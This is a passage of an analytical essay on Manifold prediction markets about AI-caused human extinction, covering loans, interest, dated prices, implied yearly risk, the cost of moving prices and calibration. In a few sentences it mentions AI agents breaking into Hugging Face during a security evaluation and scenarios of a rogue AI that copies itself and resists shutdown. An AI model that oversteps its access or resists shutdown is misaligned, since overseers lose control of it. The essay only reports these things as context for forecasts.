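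In the essay's example, someone who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting bets Ṁ100 on a fair coin, and the bet pays out after a week. Without loans, the bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 to this person. Loans of 1% a day improve that only to −Ṁ6.6, while interest of 1% a day improves it to −Ṁ0.07. Loans can never make a fair bet fully worthwhile to someone who discounts the future, because the stake leaves the account before the loans arrive, but a high enough interest rate can.

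This is correct, but loans have little effect on a one-week bet, because Manifold has lent back only about 7% of the stake by the time the coin lands. Over several years, it lends back nearly all of the stake. At ordinary discount rates, the remaining penalty in the 2030 market is about one percentage point.

Several users doubted that interest would help long-dated markets at all. AnonUser pointed out that a trader earns the same interest on a series of short bets as on one long one, so it gives them no reason to prefer the long one. Ziddletwix, a trader with about two million mana, thought the real deterrent was the lack of feedback, and asked whether Manifold would even exist in 2029. He also objected to the expense. Manifold would have to create Ṁ100,000 a year for him alone, whereas loans cost it something only when an account ends in debt. (He put the price of new mana at $1 per 100,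 ten times the 2024 rate.)

The 5% interest that Manifold introduced in January 2026 went mainly to people who bet correctly. A winning bet that would have paid Ṁ200 after a year paid Ṁ210, while shares that became worthless earned nothing. Users disagreed about whether the interest compounded. If it did, it would have exactly cancelled a 5% discount rate and made NO worth buying whenever the market price was above zero, in both the 2030 and 2100 markets. With simple interest, the break-even price in the 2100 market would still have been about 87%.

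Unlike loans, interest would have helped NO holders in an extinction market much more than YES holders. At first, YES holders could collect it by selling their shares. SG then decided it would be simpler to pay all interest when a market resolved, so YES holders in an extinction market would never receive any.

Manifold soon dropped the interest. It explained that the return of daily loans had made interest less necessary, and that the same amount of new mana could promote the site in more exciting ways. There was also no good way to pay the interest, because users could exploit daily payments in mana and found payments in shares confusing. Above all, more people than expected were creating fake markets to collect it. A user called Sketchy had announced that he would open a market called "resolves YES" and keep his mana there to earn interest.

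He could have used an extinction market instead. For someone who cares only about mana, NO on extinction already works like a savings account, and if it had paid 5%, people with no opinion about AI would have bought it. Their purchases would have lowered the price without adding any information about the risk.

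## What the price records show

Manifold charts each market's price since it opened, but outside those charts only a handful of the extinction markets' prices are dated. Some come from forum posts and others from copies of Manifold's pages saved on a known day. The 2030 market fell steeply between 2023 and early 2025, while the 2100 market moved by only one or two percentage points between early 2025 and June 2026. The dated prices are too far apart in time to show how traders responded to any particular event.

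### The dated prices

The 2023 prices in the table come from David Chee's comment, from an essay written about a year later, and from the discussion under Jack's any-cause market. The next group comes from the LessWrong survey of AI disaster forecasts. The two prices from 17 January 2025 appear in a list of related questions in Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*, a market about an Ipsos poll. The latest price is from *Markets by James Dillard*, the tracker's list of his questions.

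| Date | Market | Price |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030, probably Randall's | 25% |
| 2023 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030, creator unknown | 30% |
| Probably 2023 | Extinction from any cause before 2030, Jack's | 14% |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030, Randall's | 5% |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | The same event, Yudkowsky's question | 13% |
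| September 2024 to March 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 (four markets) | 12% or 13% each |
| 17 January 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2026 | 1% |
| 17 January 2025 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030, almost certainly Randall's | 4% |
| 12 June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity before 2100, Dillard's | 14% |

Chee did not say whose market stood at 25%, but it was most likely Randall's. The reader who objected to it called it "Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030", which is nearly the title of Randall's market. The reader's complaint that YES buyers in particular could not make money also fits Randall's market better than Yudkowsky's, which returns both sides' stakes at the start of 2027. The 30% could be from either of these markets or from another one.

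The records contain no dated prices from before June 2023 or between 2023 and September 2024. The 2030 market's record stops in early 2025, and the 2100 market's stops in June 2026. scrooge mcduck mentioned markets with a 2040 deadline but gave no price. Manifold rounds to whole percentages, so the 5% and the 4% for Randall's market could be almost the same price.

### Why the 2030 price fell

If both early identifications are right, Randall's market fell from 25% in June 2023 to 4% in January 2025. Some fall was to be expected, because there were 19 fewer months left for the event to happen.

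To see how much this explains, treat the price as a probability P and suppose that the risk is the same every year. If that yearly risk is h and the deadline is T years away, then

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

which rearranges to

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A price of 25% with about six and a half years left implies a yearly risk of 4.3%. If traders had kept to that figure, the price would have been about 20% in January 2025. It was 4%, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.8%. The passing of time therefore explains about five points of the fall, and something else must explain the other 16.

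Traders may have become less worried. Impatience is a poor explanation for such a low price, because a trader who cared only about mana and had a 5% discount rate would have stopped buying NO once the market probability fell to a little over 20%.

Manifold's 2024 overhaul could also have contributed. Ending the free loans made NO a worse investment, which should have raised the price, but it also made YES more expensive to hold, which should have lowered it. Many users were also selling positions that spring to donate their mana at the old rate. If the sellers held mostly YES, the price would have fallen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Chee had worried in 2023 about one user's large YES position, and a sale by that user could have had the same effect.

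### Prices around dated events

Showing that an event moved a price requires prices from shortly before and shortly after the event. None of the events below has both for an extinction market.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems, and on 30 May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chee's 25% figure dates from after all three events. They may have pushed the market up to 25%, or it may have been there since the winter.

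Manifold's users were following AI news at the time. *Chat GPT-4 is already here!!*, a post by a Manifold employee, describes how the market on GPT-4's launch date jumped in February 2023, when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot and people guessed that it ran on GPT-4. The guess was correct, but a separate market on it stayed at 50% to 60%. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports that a market on GPT-5 dropped in April, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training it and would not be for some time. A market on whether a new statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May fell to 10% soon after opening. It reached 92% on the morning the statement was published, partly because people who knew about the statement were buying YES.

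Traders who were right about a launch date or a letter could collect their winnings within weeks or months, so the speed of those markets doesn't show that extinction prices moved too. A trader frightened by GPT-4 could buy YES on extinction, but would profit only if other traders became frightened as well.

The loan changes are no easier to assess. The nearest prices on either side of the end of free loans in 2024 are the 25% and the 4%, but the currency change, the rush to donate and much else also happened between them. Manifold introduced margin loans and briefly paid interest in January 2026. The nearest prices to that change are from the 2100 market, which stood at 12% or 13% at least ten months earlier and at 14% five months later. A rise of one or two percentage points over more than a year could have many causes, including a single bet on the day of the count.

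One related market has prices from both before and after January 2026. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause…*, traders bet on when an AI acting unexpectedly will first kill a million people. On 7 February 2026, the prices of all eight answers and the volume, Ṁ338, were the same as in Manifold's copy from 6 June 2025, so nobody had traded in those eight months. This is weak evidence about the loan changes, because the market had only eight traders, and under the rules in force by April 2026 Manifold would not lend against a market with so few.

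The most recent price for the 2100 market is from June 2026, the month before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

The same gap covers Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned on 8 September 2026 that AI could wipe out humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained the scenarios behind such fears, including a rogue AI that copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Coxon thought extinction could happen by the end of the decade. Randall's market has similar wording, so it is the natural place to look for a reaction, but its last dated price was at least 17 months old by then. Without a newer price, the records don't show whether Coxon's warning had any effect.

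### Whether the prices agree with each other

Prices can be tested against each other without knowing the true risk. Jack's any-cause price, for example, should never be below Randall's.

A commenter under Jack's market noted that it was, but gave no figures or date. The closest available prices are Jack's 14%, probably from 2023, and the 25% that Chee mentioned in June 2023. If they were from about the same time, the gap was 11 points.

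The commenter, probably Jack himself, thought the conjunction fallacy was especially strong in forecasts of existential risk. He added in the discussion on Manifold that incentives, usually a strength of prediction markets, become a weakness on such questions. He thought AI was a much bigger danger this decade than any other threat to human existence. If so, the two prices should have been almost equal, with the any-cause price slightly higher.

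The bad incentives explain why the gap could last, but not why it arose. YES holders in both markets would go unpaid if humanity went extinct, which should lower both prices. The gap more likely arose because the two questions attracted different people. Someone who worries about AI is more likely to open a market with AI in the title and to buy YES there. The conjunction fallacy could add to the gap.

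Traders who cared only about mana should still have narrowed the gap. Over six and a half years, buying NO returned about 4.5% a year in Randall's market at 25% and about 2.3% in Jack's at 14%. Traders therefore had good reason to buy NO in Randall's market first, and enough of them doing so would have brought its price down towards Jack's. Randall's price did later fall below 14%, but there is no record of Jack's price at that time.

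Small contradictions also occur in markets where YES holders can expect to be paid. The LessWrong survey found Manifold markets on the size of an AI disaster before 2029 that gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths but only a 55% chance of at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, and probably nobody had bothered to correct a one-point error. Neglect is a less plausible explanation for an 11-point gap between two better-known markets.

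Another comment under Jack's market describes a similar problem on Metaculus, where nobody bets. Users there gave human extinction by 2100 a higher probability when the question had a condition attached than when an otherwise identical question had none. The difference could be justified, because a condition can make extinction more likely. The commenter also cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise where estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 1% to 6%. Those estimates covered every cause, but even the highest is less than half the price of Dillard's market, which covers only AI.

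When markets differ only in their deadlines, those with later deadlines have higher prices, as they should. In January 2025, the market on extinction by AI before 2026 stood at 1%, and the one for before 2030 stood at 4%. In the LessWrong survey, the markets with later deadlines were all priced above Randall's 5%. The survey suggests two reasons why Randall's price was so far below Yudkowsky's for the same deadline. Only NO can win in Randall's market, and people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find Yudkowsky's question.

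Markets that define the event more broadly give mixed results. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur within a three-month period, stood at 5% on 16 March 2025. This is consistent with a 4% chance of extinction two months earlier, and would leave about one percentage point for a catastrophe with survivors. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. He thought that a market able to pay out was really about the less likely case in which half a billion people die and Manifold keeps working. Traders who followed that reasoning would set the price well below the chance of the event in the title, but with only seven traders, it is hard to say whether any did.

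The market on whether a rogue AI would cause a million deaths before 2030 stood at 3% in June 2025, lower than the March price in the market on AI killing 5% of humanity. The million-death market counts only deaths from behaviour that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted. That restriction could explain the lower price, but so could the fact that hardly anyone was trading.

The most puzzling comparison is with *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a Manifold market based on five scenarios by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In one of them, "Paperclipalypse", a superintelligent AI is hostile or indifferent to humans and causes "our extinction or similar". Manifold's copy from 8 April 2025 showed this scenario at 7%, with 73 traders in the market. It was also at 7% on 15 December 2025, with 77 traders. The market includes outcomes close to extinction, and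 moderators are due to judge it in 2150, which allows 50 more years than Dillard's. Yet its price was half of Dillard's 14% in June 2026.

Definitions may explain part of the difference. A plague that terrorists designed with the help of an ordinary chatbot could count in Dillard's market but would not fit Aaronson's scenario. The format probably matters more. Traders in the Aaronson market divide 100% among five futures, and the other four all had higher prices than extinction. Benevolent AI rule stood at 38%, and a recognisable civilisation with much better technology at 36%. Someone who bets on a good future there lowers the price of extinction without having thought about it much, whereas Dillard's market covers only extinction. According to the Aaronson market's description, 2150 is too late for "profit-seeking bets", so few people will trade to bring the two prices together.

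Isaac King's market is on what experts in 2100 will consider the right estimate, as seen in 2023, of the risk of AI-caused extinction before 2075. It stood at 36% on 17 January 2025 and 38% on 13 September 2025, according to Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*. That is about three times the price of extinction by 2060 or 2080. The prices don't contradict each other, because King's market is on a future opinion about the risk and also covers fates worse than extinction.

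### What the prices imply per year

By the formula above, a 14% risk between 12 June 2026 and the end of 2099 is about 0.2% a year. At that rate, the risk from June 2026 to the start of 2030 is about 0.7%. There is no 2030 market price from the same day to compare with this. If traders had kept to the yearly risk implied by that market's 4% price in January 2025, the price on that day in June 2026 would have been about 3%.

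The LessWrong survey gives a better comparison because it quotes both markets at about the same time. The 2030 market was at 5% and the 2100 market was at 12% or 13%. If the yearly risk were constant, that 2100 price would imply a 2030 price of about 0.9%, less than a fifth of the actual one. Taken literally, the two prices imply a risk of about 1% a year until 2030 and little more than 0.1% a year for the rest of the century.

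A 14% risk by 2100 is consistent with very different risks by 2030, depending on how the risk changes over time. Each row of this table adds up to 14% by 2100.

| How the yearly risk changes | Yearly risk in June 2026 | Chance before 2030 | Chance from 2030 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from zero | 0% | 0.04% | 14% |
| Stays the same | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| Halves every ten years | 1% | 3.3% | 10.7% |
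| Halves every five years | 2.1% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The survey's prices fit a risk of extinction that is concentrated in the near future. They imply about seven or eight percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2060, but no more than about one between 2060 and 2150. The risk would follow this pattern if the main danger came with the first superintelligent systems and people who survived those years were fairly safe afterwards. It would instead rise over time if AI systems became steadily more capable and nobody found a reliable way to control them.

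The survey interprets this to mean that forecasters considered an AI catastrophe unlikely after 2060. Another possible explanation is that traders paid little attention to the dates. Markets with deadlines in 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all involve a very long wait, and hardly anyone has a reason to work out how much 90 extra years should add to the probability. Traders who think there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that AI will eventually kill everyone may bet each market to about that level, in which case the yearly figures don't reflect anyone's actual forecast.

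The market on a million deaths, which had eight traders, shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its prices imply a risk of about 0.7% a year before 2030 and about 3.5% a year between 2075 and 2100, with a dip between 2050 and 2075. The dip is hard to explain with any theory of AI, and with only Ṁ338 traded, it probably doesn't reflect one.

Yearly figures also have a more basic problem, which is that they can't show whether a price reflects the risk traders saw or the return they wanted. The yearly risk that a price implies almost equals the yearly return on buying NO and holding it, because both depend on the cost of a NO share and the length of the wait. In June 2023 the implied risk was 4.3% a year and the return about 4.5%. A trader who wanted a return of about 4.5% and had no opinion about AI would have been willing to buy NO at the same price as one who ignored returns and thought the risk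 was 4.3% a year.

Even so, a yearly rate makes it easier to compare the prices with what people say in public. After Coxon's warning, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year, about five times the constant rate in Dillard's market, which would give 2% over ten years. But Hubinger's estimate and the June price of 14% by 2100 are compatible if the yearly risk halves every five years, because nearly 11% would then fall in the first decade.

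## Who holds the positions and how far one trader can move the price

A commenter under Kendiukhov's list called the extinction markets "mana-weighted polls". If that is right, a yearly risk calculated from the price could be the rough opinion of hundreds of people, or mostly the opinion of one user with a lot of mana. There is little public evidence on who holds the shares. Manifold's pricing formula is more informative, because it shows how little a single trader has to spend to raise a low price and how much other people have to spend to bring it back down.

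### The traders

The 814 people in the 2100 market had traded an average of about Ṁ5,200 each by 12 June 2026, according to *James Dillard*, the Accrue tracker page that lists the market. The average was about Ṁ740 in Dillard's market on the 2026 NBA championship and about Ṁ890 in his market on whether people will treat a language model as a religious authority. Either some people in the 2100 market made very large bets, or they traded back and forth many times. Accrue gives only totals, so readers can't tell from it how the shares are divided or who has the most.

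Only one large holder is named in the public discussions, a user called Catnee, who held YES. People's reasons for their views are easier to find than their positions. Jack, whom David Chee described as Manifold's top trader, defended the 14% price of his any-cause extinction market to a sceptic who couldn't see how extinction would happen. The sceptic thought that even a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, and that the unknown effects of superintelligence were a bigger worry in a few decades than in the next seven years. The sceptic put the chance of a catastrophe in the low single digits, in percent, and the chance of total extinction about ten times lower. Someone with that view ought to find 14% far too high, but neither user said what shares they held.

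People who work in AI also trade on Manifold. A user called Hyperion saw the May 2023 statement on AI risk before its publication and bet YES on its release. He said afterwards that some of the other YES bettors were in the AI world and that the NO bettors largely were not. He also warned that insiders trade heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets. Someone at an AI company may learn earlier than others how capable the next models are, though no insider knows whether humanity will survive to 2100.

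Some of Manifold's traders are programs. *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) describes a "Humans Vs. Bots" tournament with a prize of 250,000 mana, in which all the bots seemed to be making small profits. It also describes a simple bot that would get the probability of an event from ChatGPT and bet accordingly. In 2026, accounts with a robot symbol commented on a Manifold market about AI researchers' estimates of extremely bad outcomes. One asked the market's creator to confirm which survey question counted, since researchers had given a median of 5% when asked about AI's overall impact and 10% when asked about humans losing control.

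Those comments don't show that bots bet on extinction. If bots do, they could affect the price in an unusual way, because a bot that bets only on its own forecast would buy NO at 14% whenever its forecast was lower, even though the mana might be locked up until the next century.

### Catnee and the pegging charge

In June 2023, Chee's "main concern" about the 25% price for extinction by AI before 2030 was Catnee's YES holding. Chee didn't say how many shares Catnee had or why Catnee had bought them. The buying on both sides and the absence of huge limit orders reassured him.

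The absence of large orders is good evidence that nobody was actively defending the price that day, but weaker evidence of how the price got there. A trader who buys a large block of YES raises the price at once. If they keep the shares, the price stays up without any standing order until other people buy enough NO to undo the rise.

Buying on both sides isn't very reassuring either. Chee's own post described a market on whether the AI risk statement would appear by the end of May. Several YES bettors who knew it was coming agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep collecting cheap shares without drawing attention. For a while the price hovered around 50%, with plenty of people betting each way, while this small group built up large positions.

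In a 2024 EA Forum discussion, a frequent Manifold user wrote that Catnee had been the biggest winner in Whales vs Minnows, the most extreme of the site's "whalebait" markets, where traders bet almost entirely on how much other rich traders would spend. The user added that Catnee had since lost all of those winnings to bad predictions. It isn't clear whether Catnee won the mana before or after Chee's comment, so it may not have paid for the extinction shares. But losing that much would have given Catnee a reason to sell the shares, which makes it somewhat more likely that a sale caused part of the 2030 market's fall.

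The discussion had started with a post by a critic of Manifold, who wrote that in a handful of long-term markets, often on extinction by AI, "a small number of very rich people have pegged the value" where they wanted it, although this was almost certain to lose them mana. The critic accepted that these people might be trying to do the right thing by drawing attention to the danger, but called the result an "oligarchic market failure".

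The frequent user answered most of the post's complaints point by point but agreed that the usual incentives fail for extinction markets on any platform "because you'd be dead". They argued that, on Manifold in general, fortunes from whalebait and popular questions weren't distorting prices much. Question creators who were also top traders, such as Jack, had about ten times the net worth of the richest creators who weren't. This is a fair defence of the election markets, but it doesn't help extinction markets much, because good forecasters have little reason to spend their larger fortunes on a question that will pay them almost nothing for decades.

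Chee and the critic may both have been right, because Chee described one market on one day and the critic wrote about several markets a year later. The critic named no trader, price or order. A dated list of holders and open limit orders would settle the question, but the surviving records of these markets don't include one.

The prices give indirect evidence on whether rich users are holding these markets up, and that evidence differs by deadline. If rich users were holding up the 2030 market in 2024, they had given up or run out of mana by early 2025, when its price was 4% or 5%. The prices for later deadlines fit the claim better. The four markets with deadlines from 2060 to 2150 had almost the same price in the LessWrong survey, and the 2100 market had barely moved by June 2026. Prices like these could come from a few people defending a level they liked, or from hardly anyone having a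 reason to trade.

### What it costs to move the price

Manifold's market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, every mana that someone bets creates one new YES share and one new NO share. If the bet is on YES, the new NO shares go into the pool, and the trader gets the new YES shares plus some YES shares from the pool.

The number of extra shares follows from a rule in Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022). The market maker keeps a weighted geometric mean of the numbers of YES and NO shares in its pool constant. In the simplest case the weights are equal, so the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares is always L², where L is the pool size. At a price of 50%, the pool contains L shares of each kind.

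The price of YES is the fraction of the pool that consists of NO shares. At a price p, the pool therefore contains L × √(p/(1 − p)) NO shares. Since each mana bet on YES adds one NO share to the pool, the cost of raising the price from a to b is the increase in that number:

cost of buying YES = L × (√(b/(1 − b)) − √(a/(1 − a)))

A bet on NO adds YES shares instead, so the cost of lowering the price from b back to a is

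cost of buying NO = L × (√((1 − a)/a) − √((1 − b)/b))

With a pool size of 10,000, raising the price from 10% to 25% costs about Ṁ2,440, and buying NO shares to return it to 10% costs about Ṁ12,680. Each trade buys about 15,120 shares, at an average of Ṁ0.16 per YES share and Ṁ0.84 per NO share.

| Price range, with a pool size of 10,000 | Cost of raising the price with YES | Cost of lowering it again with NO |
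|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | Ṁ1,290 | Ṁ55,910 |
| 4% to 14% | Ṁ1,990 | Ṁ24,210 |
| 10% to 25% | Ṁ2,440 | Ṁ12,680 |
| 25% to 50% | Ṁ4,230 | Ṁ7,320 |
| 50% to 75% | Ṁ7,320 | Ṁ4,230 |

YES buyers' cost advantage grows as the price falls further below 50%, and above 50% the advantage passes to NO buyers. This also happens in markets on other subjects. For example, a fan trying to raise the price on a basketball team with little chance of winning has the same advantage over better-informed traders who bet NO.

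In an extinction market at 10%, though, it means that one committed YES buyer can outweigh five NO buyers who each spend as much. The effect is large even for a newcomer with the free Ṁ1,000. If the price is 14% and the pool size is 10,000, spending it all on YES raises the price to 20%, while spending it all on NO lowers the price only to 13%. A rich trader could do far more. In a pool ten times as big, going from 14% to 50% would cost about Ṁ60,000, or 3% of a fortune like Ziddletwix's two million mana. (Nothing suggests that he has tried.)

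The formula agrees with Manifold's published example, in which a Ṁ100 bet on YES at 50% might buy 150 shares. If fees are left out and the pool size is 100, it gives exactly 150 shares and a new price of 80%. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2024), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, give another way to check it. They thank Manifold for helping to work out the cost of trading with this kind of market maker, which they write in terms of shares sold. If Y and N are the numbers of YES and NO shares sold so far, a trade costs the increase in

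C = ½ × (Y + N + √(4L² + (Y − N)²))

At a price of 10% and a pool size of 10,000, traders have bought about 26,670 more NO shares than YES shares. If the market maker sells them another 15,120 YES shares, C rises by about 2,440, the same cost as before.

The simple version is exact only for a market with equal weights. Under the 2022 rules, creators set the weights by choosing an opening probability. If a market opened at 10% with 10,000 shares of each kind, raising it to 25% would cost about Ṁ1,160, and lowering it back to 10% would cost about Ṁ6,280. Both costs are about half those in the simple version, but the second is still more than five times the first.

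Adding liquidity can also change the weights. A user complained on Manifold that the site fixes them at one half in Set markets, which have several answers, and so wastes part of any subsidy added when an answer isn't at exactly 50%. Without the pool sizes and weights of the 2030 and 2100 markets, nobody can calculate exactly what it would cost to move their prices. A subsidy that doubles a pool doubles the cost of both pushing the price and pushing it back.

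The calculations also leave out trading fees, which Manifold has changed several times. Under an early schedule, the fee was 10% of the bet multiplied by the market's probability, after the bet, that the bet would lose. That would have added about Ṁ180 to the cost of moving the price from 10% to 25% and about Ṁ130 to the cost of moving it back, which hardly affects the comparison.

### Limit orders

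Manifold matches bets with limit orders before it uses the pool, so a large limit order can make it much more expensive to move the market past the order's price. The effect is lopsided here too. An order for Ṁ10,000 of YES at 14% buys about 71,400 shares, and other traders have to spend about Ṁ61,400 on NO to use it up before the price can fall below 14%. An order for Ṁ10,000 of NO at 14% buys only about 11,600 shares, and YES buyers can use it up for about Ṁ1,600.

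So it costs much less to stop an extinction price from falling than to stop it from rising. A few rich users could have done what the EA Forum critic described by leaving large YES orders in place. Chee would have seen such orders in June 2023, and he said there were none.

Other people leave orders on both sides of the price to profit as it rises and falls. *Designing Prediction Markets* gives the example of someone who buys YES shares at $0.60, sells them at $0.65 and keeps the difference. In the market on the AI risk statement, a user called Mira offered to buy YES at 40% and NO at 60%. Each pair of YES and NO shares cost Ṁ0.80 and was redeemed for Ṁ1.

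This is one of the few ways to make mana on extinction markets without waiting for the deadline or predicting the long-run price. Someone who buys YES at 10% and NO at 18% pays Ṁ0.92 for a pair and gets Ṁ1 back immediately. Orders like these steady the price and create buying on both sides, even if the traders who place them have no opinion about AI. That is another reason not to read too much into the stability Chee noticed.

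### Whether opponents correct the price

Defenders of prediction markets argue that anyone who manipulates a price away from the truth will lose money to other traders who bet against them. Traders did respond this way in the first days of the statement market. A user called Firstuserhere made the price jump with YES bets of around Ṁ300, or $3 at the time, and other traders quickly pushed it back down after each one. They expected to collect their winnings within ten days, though they turned out to be wrong about the outcome.

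In an extinction market the profit is the same size but arrives much later. Suppose one person spends Ṁ2,440 to push the price from 10% to 25%, and others spend Ṁ12,680 to push it back. If humanity survives, the others receive Ṁ15,120. Their profit is the Ṁ2,440 the YES buyer lost, a return of 19%. In early December 2026, that would have been nearly 6% a year in the 2030 market but only about 0.24% a year in the 2100 market. The reply is therefore reasonable for the 2030 market, and the low price there in early 2025 is consistent with it. In the 2100 market, people who only want mana have little reason to bet against a stubborn YES buyer.

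Opponents can't easily take their profit early, either. Once they have pushed the price back to 10%, their 15,120 NO shares are worth about Ṁ13,600 at the new price, so on paper they are more than Ṁ900 ahead. But selling the shares to the market maker would push the price back up, and they would get back only the Ṁ12,680 they had paid. Frongillo and colleagues call this path independence. A series of trades costs the same as a single trade with the same result, so a trader who buys shares and sells them back, with no other trades in between, gains nothing. To make a profit before the deadline, the NO buyers need somebody else to buy NO after them, or the YES buyer to sell.

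A large YES holder could lower the price far more easily than the opponents could. With a pool size of 10,000, taking the price from 25% to 5% by buying NO costs about Ṁ26,270. Someone who already owns about 29,750 YES shares can cause the same drop by selling them, and would receive about Ṁ3,480. If Catnee's holding was large compared with the pool, the price in 2023 depended heavily on whether that one trader stayed in the market.

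In most markets, traders on the NO side make up for their higher costs by betting more. Jack sizes some of his bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. At a price of 14%, someone following the rule who puts the chance at 1% would stake 93% of their mana on NO, because they think the bet is very likely to win. Someone who puts the chance at 25% would stake 13% on YES. The optimist's stake is about seven times as big, which makes up for a NO share costing about six times as much as a YES share at that price.

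Extinction upsets this balance. Hardly anyone will commit 93% of their mana until 2100, and Manifold's loans don't help much, since a NO buyer needs about Ṁ254,000 of equity to borrow the whole Ṁ12,680 against one market. A YES buyer needs only about Ṁ49,000 to borrow Ṁ2,440. But under the rule, a trader should buy no YES shares, because they will never pay out. People who buy YES to make a point don't follow the rule and will stake up to whatever they're happy to lose.

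The EA Forum critic suggested that Manifold could tax its users to make their influence more equal. A tax might stop the richest users from holding a large market's price in place, but it wouldn't stop traders from moving the price in a market with a pool of 10,000, where going from 10% to 25% costs about $2.44 at the 2024 rate.

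## Whether Manifold's accuracy on other questions carries over

Manifold's prices have been fairly accurate on ordinary questions, even though one determined buyer can often move them for a few dollars. It is reasonable to cite that record in support of the 2100 market's 14% price, but the record comes from markets that typically closed after about a month, and someone was always around to resolve them, whatever the answer.

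### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If Manifold is well calibrated, about 14% of the markets priced at 14% resolve YES. The Brier score measures how close forecasts came to what happened. It is the average squared difference between the price and the outcome over many questions, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0, so lower scores are better. A market at 14% scores 0.02 if it resolves NO and 0.74 if it resolves YES. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

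A forecaster can score well without knowing much. Suppose 14% of a set of questions resolve YES, and a forecaster gives each one a 14% chance. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.12, without knowing anything about the individual questions. In December 2025, Manifold was telling visitors that a score between 0.1 and 0.2 is "very good".

### The record on ordinary questions

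Manifold's own score was 0.173 in March 2026, based on about 91,000 trades. According to Manifold's *Calibration*, the site takes a 2% sample of past trades every hour from resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. It records the price around each trade and checks how often markets at that price resolved YES. This method gives more weight to markets with more trades. It also counts bad trades that other users corrected immediately, so Manifold says its markets may be more accurate than the score suggests.

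In 2023 Manifold published an analysis by Vincent Luczkow, who grouped markets by their price halfway through their lives and counted how many in each group resolved YES. The prices matched the share of YES resolutions well. The post recommended Manifold's markets as a "realistic outside view" on worrying possibilities, but added that this was perhaps less true of AI extinction.

The best recent evidence comes from *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reconstructed the price histories of 6,272 Manifold markets on events outside their creators' own lives. The median market lasted 33 days. The markets' last prices before closing had a Brier score of 0.049 and averaged 42.8%, while 41.9% of the markets resolved YES. Earlier prices leaned further towards YES.

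| When Chen and colleagues read the price | How far prices overstated YES |
|---|---|
| One day after opening | 5.5 points |
| Seven days after opening | 6.5 points |
| Halfway through the market's life | 2.7 points |
| Seven days before closing | 1.3 points |
| Last price | 0.9 points |

Much of this tilt probably comes from the opening price. Nine in ten of these markets opened at 50%, and traders needed time to bring them down. That explanation doesn't fit the 2100 market, which is years old and has been far below 50% since its earliest dated price.

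Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of question, even though traders used the same site and currency. Chen and colleagues found that when users opened markets on their own goals, such as going to the gym, the last prices overstated YES by 4.4 points and had a Brier score of 0.105.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* analyzes every resolved yes-or-no market on the site, as collected by an AI model, except those that were very short or had fewer than three traders. Users had tagged 464 of the remaining markets as AI safety, and 24% of those resolved YES. Answering 24% every time would have scored 0.184. By the post's figures, the actual prices scored about 0.164 three days after opening and 0.134 at the midpoint. Prices were therefore only slightly better than the base rate at first, and in markets due to run for a year, opening prices added almost no information to the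 base rate.

The post also found that accuracy stopped improving once a market's volume passed about 10,000 mana. Manifold's data show no gain in calibration beyond 10 to 20 traders. So the 2100 market's many traders and heavy volume don't make it more trustworthy than a market of moderate size.

These figures are rough. A commenter pointed out that the author had selected markets by how long they lasted and how many traders they ended up with, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. The author agreed and decided to hide the post while looking for a better method.

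### Manifold against its rivals

A critic on the EA Forum compared Manifold's Brier score of 0.168 with Metaculus's 0.111, but acknowledged that the two sites' questions differ in part. Brier scores depend heavily on which questions a site asks and when someone reads the forecast. Manifold scores 0.173 by its own method and 0.049 by its last prices. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported a score of 0.126 from Metaculus's track record page, and a commenter later found 0.092 on the same page. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* gives a score of 0.025 for 7,661 real-money markets, which is about half of Manifold's 0.049 but doesn't mean that Polymarket forecasts twice as well.

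Comparisons on identical questions are more useful, and they also favour Metaculus. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* covers 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The Brier score, averaged over the time both versions of a question were open, was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64. The author disclosed working for Metaculus. The questions were not a random sample, many were about the war in Ukraine, and far more people had forecast them on Metaculus.

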